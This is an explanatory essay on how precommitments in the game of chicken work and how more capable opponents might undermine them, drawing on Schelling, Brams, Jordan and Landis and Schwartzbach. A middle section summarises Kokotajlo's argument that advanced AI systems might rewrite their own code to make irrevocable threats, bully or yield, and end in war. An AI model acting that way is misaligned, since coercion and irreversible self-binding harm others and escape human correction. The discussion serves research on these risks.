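# How Precommitments Can Be Undermined by More Capable Strategic Agents

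## The game of chicken and what a commitment does in it

A precommitment is a step that a player takes before a conflict to remove the option of backing down, or to attach a penalty to it. Game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats precommitment as a source of bargaining power, because a player who visibly cannot retreat may leave the opponent with no better option than to give way. Generals have burned the bridges behind their own armies for this reason, and union leaders have worked up their members before a wage negotiation until the leaders could no longer settle for less.

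In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling put commitment at the centre of the theory of conflict. He denied that intelligence, skill in debate, money or physical strength always help a bargainer, and said they often hurt, so the more capable side need not have the advantage. It is open to dispute whether this still holds against an opponent with much better foresight, speed, persuasion or control of the surroundings. Such an opponent might have no better options than anyone else when facing a car with no steering wheel, or might find a way to stop the commitment from being made or from binding. Judging this requires knowing exactly what a commitment changes, which is usually shown with the game of chicken.

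### Payoffs and equilibria

Two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses and the other wins. If both go straight, they crash. *Elements of Game Theory* (Georgiou, 2015) defines the game by how each driver ranks the outcomes, from best to worst: winning, both swerving, losing, and crashing. Any payoffs in that order make a game of chicken. The running example uses 1 for a win, 0 when both swerve, -1 for a loss and -10 for a crash. In each cell, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

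| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

The payoffs already include everything the drivers care about, pride as well as broken bones.

Each driver's best action depends on what the other does. If the other driver swerves, going straight gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If the other driver goes straight, swerving gives a payoff of −1 instead of −10. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains this as a prediction for every player in which each player's predicted strategy maximizes their expected payoff, given the predictions for the others. A player who believes the prediction has no reason to depart from it. Chicken has two such equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that each driver picks one action with certainty. In one,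 A goes straight and B swerves, and in the other, the roles are reversed.

There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random with fixed odds. Let q be the probability that the other driver goes straight. Swerving yields -1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is -q. Going straight yields 1 with probability 1 - q and -10 with probability q, so its expected payoff is 1 - 11q. A driver is willing to randomize only when these payoffs are equal, which happens at q = 0.1. So each driver goes straight one time in ten. The cars crash with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Each driver wins 9% of the time, both swerve the other 81%, and each has an expected payoff of -0.1. Both would do better by agreeing to swerve, but that is not an equilibrium, because either driver could then go straight and win.

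By the same algebra, if a crash has a payoff of -D, each driver goes straight with probability 1/D. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, analyses an international crisis with the same payoffs except that disaster is worth -5. He finds that each side escalates with probability 20%, which gives a 4% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of -0.2 for each side.

Chicken has three equilibria, so identifying them is not enough to predict what the players will do. Myerson argues that rationality alone cannot pick among the equilibria in such games, so anything in the players' history or surroundings that draws their attention to one equilibrium may determine which they play. In Myerson's example, two people can each claim an asset or defer to the other, and they choose an equilibrium based on a shared idea of who owns it. Two drivers on an empty road may have no such shared idea.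 A driver can't opt out either, because, as Georgiou notes, refusing to play a determined opponent amounts to swerving.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

Suppose that driver A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, in full view of B. Collins uses this old example in *Strategic moves and commitment* to show how a game with one stage turns into a game with two. Before the throw, the game was simultaneous, so each driver had to choose without knowing the other's choice. Afterwards it is sequential, with A as the leader, who acts first, and B as the follower, who responds to A's action. B can swerve and get -1 or go straight and get -10, so B swerves and A gets 1.

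Games of this kind can be solved by backward induction, which means working out what the player making the last decision will do, then using that answer to solve the decision before it. Slantchev does this for a country that can burn a bridge behind its own troops before the crisis begins. If it burns the bridge, the other side sees that escalation would bring disaster and backs down, giving the country a payoff of 1. If it leaves the bridge standing, it gets the mixed equilibrium's payoff of -0.2. The country therefore burns the bridge. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that every player's plan is still the best one from each later point onward, so no player relies on a bluff. Reinhard Selten introduced that test in 1965. According to Myerson, he was among the theorists who credited Schelling with first seeing how important it is to be able to make a firm commitment.

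In the running example, throwing out the steering wheel raises a driver's expected payoff from -0.1 to 1, a gain of 1.1, if the driver would otherwise have expected the mixed equilibrium. The gain is 2 if both sides expected that driver to lose, and zero if they already expected that driver to win.

Schelling treats the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. A's commitment changes only what B can expect. It does not guarantee that A wins, because B is still free to drive on.

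B is now unwillingly in a position that lawyers know from accident cases, and that Schelling discussed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Before an accident, there is often a period in which one party can still prevent the collision and the other can no longer turn or stop. Legally, the party who can still act has the "last clear chance" and is responsible for the accident. In strategy, the same position is a handicap. If both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to whoever arranges matters to suit themselves and leaves the last clear chance to the other. When a protester lies down in front of a bulldozer, their commitment becomes fully believable once the machine can stop faster than they can get out of the way, because only the operator can then prevent bloodshed.

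The other side must therefore still have a way out. The chapter cites the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed troops with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter an attack, but left the enemy an escape route when the Greeks had to charge a hill. Slantchev interprets the American decision to use a naval blockade in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis the same way. An air strike on the Soviet missiles would have forced Moscow either to fight back or to accept a humiliation it would have considered worse than a limited fight. The blockade let Moscow decide whether to run it, knowing that Washington would prefer to fight if it did.

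### A commitment as a penalty on oneself

Throwing away the steering wheel is an extreme case of commitment. Schelling's formal definition is broader and covers any player who "selectively reduces—visibly and irreversibly—some of his own payoffs". The player reduces the payoffs of the action they want to rule out. Throwing the wheel away is like attaching a penalty to swerving that is so large its exact size does not matter. Most real penalties for backing down, such as a forfeited deposit or a damaged reputation, are finite, and their size matters a great deal.

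Suppose A must pay a penalty p for swerving, on top of the game's own payoffs. A's payoffs become:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | -p | -1 - p |
| **A goes straight** | 1 | -10 |

If B swerves, A prefers to go straight with or without the penalty. The penalty can change A's choice only in the right-hand column, where B goes straight. There, going straight is better for A only if -10 is greater than -1 - p, that is, if p is greater than 9. Above 9, going straight is A's dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever B does. The equilibrium in which A loses and the mixed equilibrium both disappear. B can see this from the table, so B swerves.

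A penalty below 9 does not commit A to going straight and can leave A worse off. If p = 4, A still swerves when B goes straight, since losing now costs 5 and crashing costs 10. Both pure equilibria survive, and A loses more than before in the one where A swerves. In the mixed equilibrium, B now has to go straight half the time to keep A indifferent, while A still goes straight one time in ten. The chance of a crash rises from 1% to 5%, and A's expected payoff falls from -0.1 to -4.5. Schelling works through a similar table with a threshold of 2 and concludes that a player who can only arrange a smaller penalty will not bother, because it would simply be a loss.

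The same arithmetic applies to bargaining over a house. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Buying above $16,000 would gain the buyer less than $4,000 before the $5,000 forfeit, so the buyer now prefers no deal to a higher price. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

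In the running example, the gap of 9 between losing and crashing is what matters. A driver can close it with a penalty or by making the crash less terrible. Schelling suggests, half seriously, that the right of way belongs to the first driver with full and visible insurance against every contingency, because that driver no longer has any reason to avoid an accident. The other driver cannot do the same, because no company will sell a second policy once the first is in force. For Schelling, commitments also include manoeuvres that destroy the option of backing down, such as driving too fast to stop in time, and arrangements that hand the decision to someone with a motive to carry out the commitment.

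A commitment is a move in a longer game, so none of this requires a separate theory of commitment. Schelling takes a small game in which one player can commit to either of two actions or to neither, and writes it out with the commitment stage included, as a single table with twelve strategies for that player and eight for the opponent. In the solution, the player commits and gets 5 instead of 2, while the opponent gets 2 instead of 5. Who benefits from a commitment depends on the longer game's rules about who can commit, in what order, and what the other side can see.

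### How sure the other driver has to be

So far B has known for certain that A is committed, but B can have reason to swerve without that certainty. Let b be B's probability that A will go straight no matter what, and suppose that an uncommitted A would swerve. B's expected payoff is -b from swerving and 1 - 11b from going straight, so swerving is better when b is above 0.1. If B suspects that an uncommitted A might also go straight, the threshold for b is lower, because swerving is better whenever the total probability that A goes straight is above 0.1.

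A worse crash makes B easier to deter, but it also means that A needs a heavier penalty for swerving to make the commitment real. If each driver loses 100 in a crash, B should swerve once the perceived chance that A will go straight passes 0.01, so even slight doubts about A's ability to turn could be enough. But because A would lose just as much, the penalty that would keep A on course must now exceed 99 instead of 9.

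The belief threshold also explains why a player may deliberately make only a partial commitment. In *We haven't got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) argue that a careful strategist uses the smallest threat that will work. A successful threat never has to be carried out, however terrible it is, but threats can fail and disasters can happen by accident. If only a huge threat is available, the strategist can scale it down by making it probabilistic. In the running example, a steering lock that engages 11% of the time would be enough, provided that B knows the odds and expects A to swerve when it doesn't engage. B would then get -0.11 from swerving and -0.21 from going straight. Schelling called this brinkmanship. It requires the player to give up control over whether the disaster happens while keeping control over how likely it is, which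 Dixit and colleagues warn is hard to do safely.

### Threats and promises

A commitment in the narrow sense fixes what a player will do regardless of what the other does, while a threat fixes how a player will respond to the other's move. Schelling describes a threat as a commitment to a strategy for the second move. A player in chicken has little need for threats, since moving first already secures the best outcome. Threats matter when the other side acts first. Collins gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. The customer gets -1 from complaining and 1 from keeping quiet, so the company expects silence and serves the customer badly. By the reasoning that gave 9 in chicken, a penalty above 2 for keeping quiet would make complaining the better choice.

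In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) regards this weakness as inherent in threats, which are implausible because carrying them out would hurt the person who makes them. Two of his remedies are to bind oneself irrevocably, as with the missing steering wheel, and to put up a forfeit, as with the finite penalty.

A promise commits a player to something the other side wants. According to Slantchev, a threat burdens the player who makes it if it fails, while a promise does so if it succeeds. In practice, players often use the two together. Schelling imagines one robber with six bullets holding up twenty people. The twenty can win without losing anyone if they can commit both to rushing the robber and to sparing the robber's life afterwards. Without the promise, the robber may see surrender as no better than shooting.

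### What a commitment needs in order to work

A commitment wins the game only if several conditions hold together, and a sufficiently capable opponent can attack each of them.

The player must be able to bear the losses that a commitment brings. These come mainly from setting it up and from the risk that the other driver fails to yield, since a driver who never swerves never incurs the penalty for swerving. If that risk is f, a driver without a steering wheel can expect a payoff of 1 - 11f, which beats the -0.1 of the mixed equilibrium only while f is below 0.1. Even with no risk, that driver should give up no more than 1.1 in payoff to set up the commitment.

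A commitment also has to come before the opponent has made an incompatible one. If two drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash and each gets -10. Schelling describes bargainers who deal by post, each of whom may sign a binding final offer while the other's is still on its way. If both do, neither can change their offer and there is no sale.

The opponent has to see the commitment and believe in it. Suppose A throws the steering wheel away, but B doesn't notice and still drives straight one time in ten. A's expected payoff stays at -0.1, but the chance of a crash rises from 1% to 10% and B's expected payoff drops to -1.9. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter an American attack but has not yet told the Americans about it. Telling the opponent may not be enough either, because, as Collins points out, a player can lie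 about having made a commitment that the opponent cannot observe. Schelling stresses that a claim has to come with evidence. A person can say over the telephone that a gun is loaded, but cannot show it. The commitment may be weaker if the opponent sees the evidence unclearly. An opponent who predicts well may need no evidence at all, which on one view makes foresight a handicap.

The commitment has to cover what the opponent does. Throwing away the steering wheel determines what happens if the other car keeps coming down the same road, but not if the other driver can block the road half a mile earlier. Similarly, a threat against invasion may never be triggered by salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to count as an invasion.

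Finally, the commitment must still bind when the opponent tests it. If A has a spare steering wheel under the seat, the game is still the one in the first table, and once B learns of the spare, B has no more reason to swerve than before. In a background paper on commitment in bargaining, the Nobel Prize organisation (2018) gives the general rule that commitments that are easy to reverse will not win large concessions. A player can solve this by making reversal impossible or very hard, but then has no way back after misjudging the opponent.

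## The view that a commitment beats a more capable opponent

Once A has made a commitment that meets all these conditions, B can swerve and get -1 or go straight and get -10. A cleverer driver in B's place would have the same two options with the same payoffs. On this view, greater ability doesn't help against a player who is already committed. It can even hurt, because B gives way only after understanding what A has done.

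### Strength in weakness

Schelling made this case in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), four years before *The Strategy of Conflict*. In one of his examples, a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Suppose the householder would find a stabbing on the porch as bad as losing $1,000. Paying $10 is then worthwhile if the chance that the visitor will carry out his threat is above 1%. The chance may be lower than that for a calm, well-spoken visitor, since stabbing himself is so plainly against his own interests. Bloodshot eyes suggest a man who does not weigh his interests in the usual way. Greater intelligence would only help the householder calculate this faster. A householder who could not understand the threat would be a poor target, and a visitor who knew this would threaten someone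 else. Schelling notes that the threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to comprehend it or too weak to control the people they represent.

Other kinds of weakness can help in the same way. A government that cannot collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that donors would refuse to a more competent one. Ignorance can help too. If two people are bargaining by post and one is known to be out of reach, the other cannot write to deter that person from signing a final offer, and so has to be the careful one.

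Even a false belief can strengthen a bargainer's position. Schelling imagines a cult whose members regard any offer made with the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who belongs to the cult can make a final offer by saying "$16,000, cross my heart". If a seller who does not belong says "$19,000", everyone knows that the seller is only bargaining. Even a seller who reasons much better than the buyer cannot commit to a price this way.

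Schelling took a more violent case from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who makes explosives for anarchists walks safely past the London police, who know what he does. He keeps one hand on a detonator and carries enough explosive to kill anyone who seizes him. He explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would use it. *The Art of Commitment* sets this beside a real case from the early 1950s, when British and American diplomats tried to warn the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, of the damage his dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company could do to Iran. He wore pyjamas and reportedly wept. The diplomats could not tell whether he had understood the warning, and a threat that may not be understood is hardly worth making. His behaviour did not save him, however, and in 1953 the British and American governments helped to overthrow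 him.

Schelling did not recommend madness as a policy. He thought a government that has to appear responsible in its foreign policy could not seem impetuous forever, and that the United States would have to use "brains and skill" instead of obstinacy. Intelligence is therefore still useful in this theory, but mainly before the confrontation, in building the commitment.

The evidence for this view is mostly anecdotal. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then saw it confirmed continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. But he conceded in the 1956 essay that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of his work on bargaining,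 argues that he misrepresented what happened in Cuba and Vietnam, the two conflicts he used to justify his approach. The examples show that weakness can help a bargainer, but not how often it does.

### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams, whose interest was partly theological, applied the argument to the extreme case of a player with perfect foresight. In *Superior Beings If They Exist, How Would We Know?* (first published in 1983), Brams (2007) asks how a being such as God would fare in games against ordinary people. He finds in one chapter, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, that the omniscient player loses at chicken.

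Let B be the driver with perfect foresight. B knows what A will do before choosing, and picks the better reply, swerving if A will go straight and going straight if A will swerve. A can work this out, so A knows that swerving will bring -1 and going straight will bring 1. A therefore goes straight, and B foresees this and swerves.

A wins just by deciding not to swerve, because B already knows what A will do. In Schelling's version, A also has to do something visible to the steering wheel so that B knows A won't swerve.

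The argument depends on what each driver knows about the other. B has to know A's choice while there is still time to act on it. A has to know that B has this ability, and that B dislikes crashing more than losing and will act accordingly. Brams says explicitly that B's omniscience does not guarantee the result unless A is aware of it. If A doesn't know that B can see the future and plays the mixed equilibrium, A goes straight one time in ten. B then wins 90% of the time and swerves the other 10%, for an expected payoff of 0.8, which is 0.9 higher than the -0.1 B would expect without foresight. Once A knows about B's foresight, B's payoff is instead 0.9 lower than it would be without foresight.

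A can gain by going straight even if B's predictions are sometimes wrong. Suppose B's prediction is right with probability r, whatever A does, and B always acts on it. Going straight then gives A an expected payoff of 11r - 10, and swerving gives A -r. Going straight is better if r is above 5/6, or about 83%. It also beats the -0.1 of the mixed equilibrium if r is above 90%. If B is right 95% of the time and A goes straight, the expected payoffs are 0.45 for A and -1.45 for B, and the cars crash one time in twenty. If a crash cost each driver 100 instead of 10, B would have to be right about 98% of the time for going straight to be better than swerving. An ordinary player who exploits a predictor's foresight therefore depends heavily on its accuracy, and more heavily the worse a crash would be.

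Few games have this feature. Of the 78 structurally different games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes without ties, Brams finds that chicken and five others are open to the paradox, meaning that the ordinary player gets their best outcome and the omniscient player does not. In two more games, the ordinary player can force the omniscient player into a lower-ranked outcome but gets only a second-best result. Another outcome would be at least as good for both players and better for one, but they cannot reach it if one is omniscient and the other knows it. The paradox is therefore not a general law about intelligence, but it does apply to chicken, the standard model of a contest between commitments.

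### If the drivers can move again

Brams argued that new rules might help the omniscient player, and developed an approach in which the players' first choices are not final. *Theory of Moves*, a textbook chapter on the approach, sets out the rules. Play starts in one of the four cells of the payoff table. Either player may switch actions, after which the players take turns to switch or stay. Play ends when the player whose turn it is decides to stay, or when the players return to the starting cell. The players receive only the payoffs in the cell where play ends.

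In the outcome of the paradox, B swerves and A goes straight. If B then switches to going straight, the cars are on a collision course. A moves next and can stay on course for -10 or swerve for -1, so A swerves and B wins. If A sees this coming and can move first, A does better to give up the win and swerve at once. Once both are swerving, neither driver gains by going straight again. If B did so, A would also go straight, and B would have to swerve and end up with -1 instead of 0. Two drivers who both think this far ahead can therefore settle on both swerving.

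Omnipotence can help B as well. Brams's book describes one form of it, "moving power", as the ability to keep moving after the other player has to stop. It matters if returning to the starting cell does not end the game, since the drivers could then switch for ever. Suppose B has this power and makes the first switch. A then gets a turn only when the cars are on a collision course or when both are swerving. A does best to stop where both swerve, which gives B a payoff of 0. B may instead stop as soon as A has swerved and win, so the omniscient player no longer loses in either case.

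This rescue depends on being able to leave a collision as easily as enter it. Two countries might manage that by mobilising their armies and then standing them down, but they would lose something by doing so. If each pass through the collision course lowers B's payoff by k, B's manoeuvre turns a payoff of -1 into 1 - k, so B gains only if k is below 2. The rescue also depends on A still having a steering wheel. If A has thrown it away, A cannot swerve when B switches to going straight, and B gets -10. Moving again can therefore defeat an ordinary driver who was relying on B's foresight alone, but not one who is physically committed. Brams himself describes a second paradox of omniscience, affecting six games, that a sequence of moves under his new rules may not resolve.

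Jeff Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, rejects Brams's solution. He argues that the paradox cannot be resolved in "normal games", and that omniscience is not the only divine property that can be a strategic handicap. But he does not think it always is one. Players who each try to bring about the best outcome for the others can end up with a result that is worse for everyone, and Jordan points out that this could never happen to an omniscient player.

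Jordan's reply successfully defends the paradox if a normal game is one in which each player chooses once and those choices settle the outcome. Under those rules B has only two actions, and when A goes straight, B's better action is the one that loses. Brams avoids this result by changing the rules so that players can take back a choice. He finds no mistake in the original reasoning, and he calls the game theory in his book nonstandard. Each is therefore right about a different game, and a real conflict may resemble either one, depending on whether the players can reverse their actions.

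Foresight, however, changes the standard game. In ordinary chicken, neither driver can respond to the other's choice. A driver with foresight can, which makes that driver the follower, and in chicken it is better to choose first. B loses because it is the follower, not because it is intelligent. A dull driver who watched A's steering wheel fly out of the window would also get -1.

### Racing to commit

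If the player who responds does worse, every player has a reason to commit before finding out what the others have done. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, an essay on an AI safety research forum, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this incentive could lead very capable agents into disaster. His concern is with "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether someone else's earlier bad behaviour caused the situation they face.

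Kokotajlo calls consequentialist agents both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they will give in to a credible threat because doing so then has better consequences. Concern for reputation usually keeps this in check, since even a consequentialist child will not hand over their lunch money if doing so invites more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, the agent that commits first can largely control what the later one does.

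In the running example, suppose that each driver must decide whether to throw out the steering wheel before seeing what the other has done. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium and each expects -0.1. The payoffs at this earlier stage are:

| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | -0.1, -0.1 | -1, 1 |
| **A commits** | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

This is another game of chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver commits about 11% of the time. Both commit and crash in about 1.2% of cases, and crashes between drivers who both waited bring the total crash risk to about 2%, twice that of the original game. Each driver's expected payoff in this equilibrium is about -0.2, down from -0.1 in the original game, so both would be better off if neither could remove the steering wheel.

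In *The Commitment Races problem*, whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other's commitments when it chooses, not on clock time. This is close to Brams's point about foresight. An agent that studies its opponent closely may discover a commitment to which the best response is to yield, whereas an agent that committed without looking knows of no commitment to yield to. Consequentialists therefore have a reason to stop thinking early. Kokotajlo says this pressure is greatest among agents that can examine one another's reasoning, because none of them can bluff.

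In reply to the objection that highly intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments, Kokotajlo argues that they would have to choose early, before they had done the thinking that makes them wise. He imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely but define it slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

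The two standards can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose the first side can gain up to 5 while the second still gets 10, but each unit the first side gains beyond 5 reduces the second side's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives the first side 5 and the second side 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If each side has committed itself to the standard that favours it, each will see the other's demand as bullying and punish it. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems meet many years after making their commitments and end up in all-out war, although each had only meant to protect itself.

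Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI system might bind itself simply by altering its own code, which people can't do, and that retaliating against it might be harder. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to make the commitment binding.

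Kokotajlo's argument is a conjecture about agents of a particular kind, and he calls his claims vaguely stated and weakly held. In a later note he said that it had stood the test of time so far, but the essay contains no experiment or formal proof. Its conclusion also relies heavily on the premise that the agents give in. Kokotajlo himself did not give in when another friend announced, during a board game, a commitment to make him lose if he made a certain move. Some theorists reply that rational agents would follow a similar policy and so avoid these races altogether.

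In the race to commit first, a capable agent may do badly by learning of a commitment too soon or by making one too hastily. But it doesn't follow that the less capable agent will commit first, which also limits the case against intelligence.

### What the view takes for granted

All these arguments give the more capable player few options. Brams's omniscient driver, B, knows what A will do but can't influence it, and can only swerve or go straight. If B could foresee a minute earlier that A was about to throw out the steering wheel, B could throw out their own first, let A see it, and get a payoff of 1 instead of -1. Schelling allowed for this. In his example, the buyer's binding offer of $16,000 wins only if the seller has not already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart". The view therefore assumes that the commitment has already been made when the more capable player begins to act.

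The view also assumes that the more capable player sees or predicts the commitment and believes it. A commitment can't influence an opponent who neither sees nor predicts it.

Finally, the commitment must be impossible to change. If a penalty of 12 for swerving commits A to going straight, B has no good reply while the penalty stays at 12. If B can get it reduced to 8, A will prefer to swerve when B goes straight, because A would lose 9 by swerving and 10 by crashing. Brams gives B perfect knowledge of A's choice but no way to change A's payoffs.

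## The view that a more capable opponent can get round a commitment

The opposing view is that the contest starts before A has committed. A has to build the commitment, display it and keep it in force, and B can stop A from finishing it, weaken it afterwards or go around it. Better foresight, speed or control of the surroundings makes each of these easier for B. Schelling himself supplied much of the material for this argument, since he studied how people escape threats as well as how they make them.

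### Five attacks and what they require

Each of the conditions that a commitment has to meet gives B something to attack.

| Attack | What happens in the running example | Advantage B needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the signal | A can't show B that the wheel is gone, so throwing it out gains A nothing | Control of communication |
| Raise the price of committing | Getting rid of the wheel costs A more than the 1.1 it is worth | Control of payoffs |
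| Lower the price of backing down | A's penalty for swerving falls below 9 | Control of payoffs, or persuasion |
| Act first | B throws out a wheel, or blocks the road, before A has committed | Prediction and speed |
| Act below the threshold | B edges over the centre line without doing what A is committed to crash over | Prediction of A's reaction, and persuasion about B's aims |

Cutting a telephone line stops a signal from getting through. If an audience's opinion would have held A to a promise, keeping that audience away makes it harder for A to commit. Arguing A out of a promise makes the promise easier to break.

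A player with one of the advantages in the last column may not have the others. Brams's omniscient driver, for example, predicts perfectly but isn't fast enough to commit first. So greater intelligence helps a player get round a commitment only when the player's particular strengths fit an attack that the situation allows.

Hiding the signal, making it harder for A to commit and acting first all have to happen before A is committed. As Schelling points out, being out of town when a threat arrives does no good if the person making it is already bound by it. After that, B can only try to reduce what A would lose by backing down, or stay below the threshold. A capable opponent who notices the contest late has therefore lost much of its advantage.

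### Acting before the threat exists

In Schelling's account, the best defence against a threat is to act before the threat is made. The other side then has no reason to commit itself to a punishment that would hurt both sides, because there is nothing left to prevent. Someone who can't act that quickly can commit to acting. A threat made after that commitment can't deter them and only makes the harm to both sides certain.

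Some everyday arrangements work this way. A police officer with numbered tickets that can't be erased may write down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, and then can't give in if the driver makes threats. Many universities protect instructors from angry students with a rule that nobody can change a grade once it is on record. Neither the officer nor the instructor has to outwit anyone, because the arrangement was in place before the argument began. A weaker party can therefore benefit from acting first if it prepares.

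Sometimes a player can rush only the first stage of an act. Schelling gives the example of an invasion that begins with a small advance force, too weak to take its objective. Withdrawing it would be humiliating, so sending it commits the invader to continue. The invader can then prepare the main force without worrying that the other side will try to deter the invasion with a threat.

The threatened player can also change their own payoffs in advance. If A learns in time that B has insurance against every cost of a crash, A has no reason to throw out the steering wheel, because B will go straight anyway. Schelling adds that pretending to have such payoffs may work too, but if A commits anyway, both sides lose.

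That danger limits pre-emption in general. Suppose B sees A reaching for the steering wheel and can throw out their own wheel first. If A notices and stops, B gets 1. If A doesn't stop, neither driver can turn and B gets -10. B's expected payoff from racing is 11c - 10, where c is the probability that A stops in time. Letting A go ahead gives B -1, so racing is better only if c is above 9/11, or about 82%. Being half a second faster may therefore hurt B, because it leaves A no time to react, while being a minute faster is much more valuable.

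An opponent can also exploit a player's power to commit. Schelling describes two players, North and East, who face one decision on which their interests conflict and another on which they coincide. East can threaten to spoil the common-interest decision unless North gives way on the disputed one. North is safe if he can commit himself on the disputed decision before East makes the threat. But if the players have to settle the common-interest decision first, East can demand that North begin by binding himself to give way later. If North couldn't bind himself, East would have nothing to gain from the threat. North can also defend himself by preventing communication, keeping the two decisions off the same agenda, or giving each one to a different agent who cares only about that decision.

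### When commitments can respond to one another

A commits unconditionally by throwing out the steering wheel. A more flexible commitment could depend on what B has committed to, and B's could depend on A's. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study commitments that no one can revoke and that can refer to one another's contents. They have in mind smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that their creators cannot control after release. Other users can usually read these programs, so one contract can respond to another.

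The letters of last resort illustrate the idea. In these letters, a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation is meant to deter an attack. But suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack it was meant to deter. If the prime minister had moved first, Britain could have announced that it would order no retaliation if its enemies ordered none, and would otherwise attack at once.

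In a simpler game of theirs, one player holds a coin and chooses whether to hand it over, and the other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the holder keeps the coin, because annihilation would destroy the other player too. If the other player first commits to automatic annihilation unless they get the coin, the holder gives it up. If the holder first commits to keeping the coin whatever happens, the other player can gain nothing from a threat, and the holder keeps it. The players' abilities are the same in each case, and only the order of their commitments changes.

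A game with three players can include a threat against a threat. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's games, player X first goes left or right. If X goes left, Z chooses between outcomes 1 and 2. If X goes right, Y chooses between outcomes 3 and 4. The table shows how each player ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | How the players reach it | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
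| 1 | X left, Z left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | X left, Z right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | X right, Y left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | X right, Y right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, backward induction leads to outcome 3. Z would choose outcome 2 over outcome 1, and Y would choose outcome 3 over outcome 4. X therefore compares outcome 2 with outcome 3 and goes right. The outcome is the same if only one player can commit.

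Now let X commit first and Y second. X commits to going left unless Y commits to going right. If Y refuses, X goes left and Z picks outcome 2, the worst for Y. If Y complies, the result is outcome 4, which is better for Y and the best for X. So Y complies, and Z gets their worst outcome without having had any say.

If Z can commit before X and Y do, Z can protect Y. Z commits to choosing outcome 1 instead of outcome 2 if X makes that threat. Y would then defy the threat, because defying it would lead to outcome 1, which Y prefers to outcome 4. That would leave X worse off than under outcome 3, so X doesn't make the threat and the players return to outcome 3.

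If Z commits last, the protection fails, because X and Y have already made their commitments and Z can no longer influence them. If Y has defied X, Z will have to choose between outcomes 1 and 2, and it has no reason to commit to anything but outcome 2, which it prefers. Y foresees this and gives in to X. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that if some players can upset a game's ordinary outcome by committing, giving another player the last commitment does not make the game safe.

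This strongly supports the claim that order matters, but it doesn't show that the more capable player will go first. All three players reason perfectly, and every commitment is visible and unbreakable. Landis and Schwartzbach note that the order may be random in some settings, and then speed would not help. Greater computing power might still help a player find attacks, because they show that working out whether commitments can upset a game is intractable in general, although it is easy for two-player games in which each player sees all earlier moves. In a large contest with many players, a better reasoner could therefore gain an edge that it would not have in chicken.

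Small details of the rules can also determine whether such an attack exists. Landis and Schwartzbach examine two arrangements for holding a buyer's money until a seller delivers. In the first, a buyer who falsely disputes a delivery loses a deposit. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. An honest sale gives the buyer 40, a false dispute gives 20, and no delivery gives 0. A seller who commits first can refuse to send the item unless the buyer commits to disputing its delivery falsely. The buyer then does better to comply and lose the deposit. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the attack requires a seller willing to harm the buyer for no gain. In the second arrangement, an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes settles disputes. The seller might lose a false dispute, and so no longer has a reason to provoke one.

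### Steps too small to answer

A commitment that was made first and can't be undone may still fail to cover what the opponent does. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling traces salami tactics to childhood. A child who has been told not to go in sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper. Soon the parents are telling the child not to swim out of sight.

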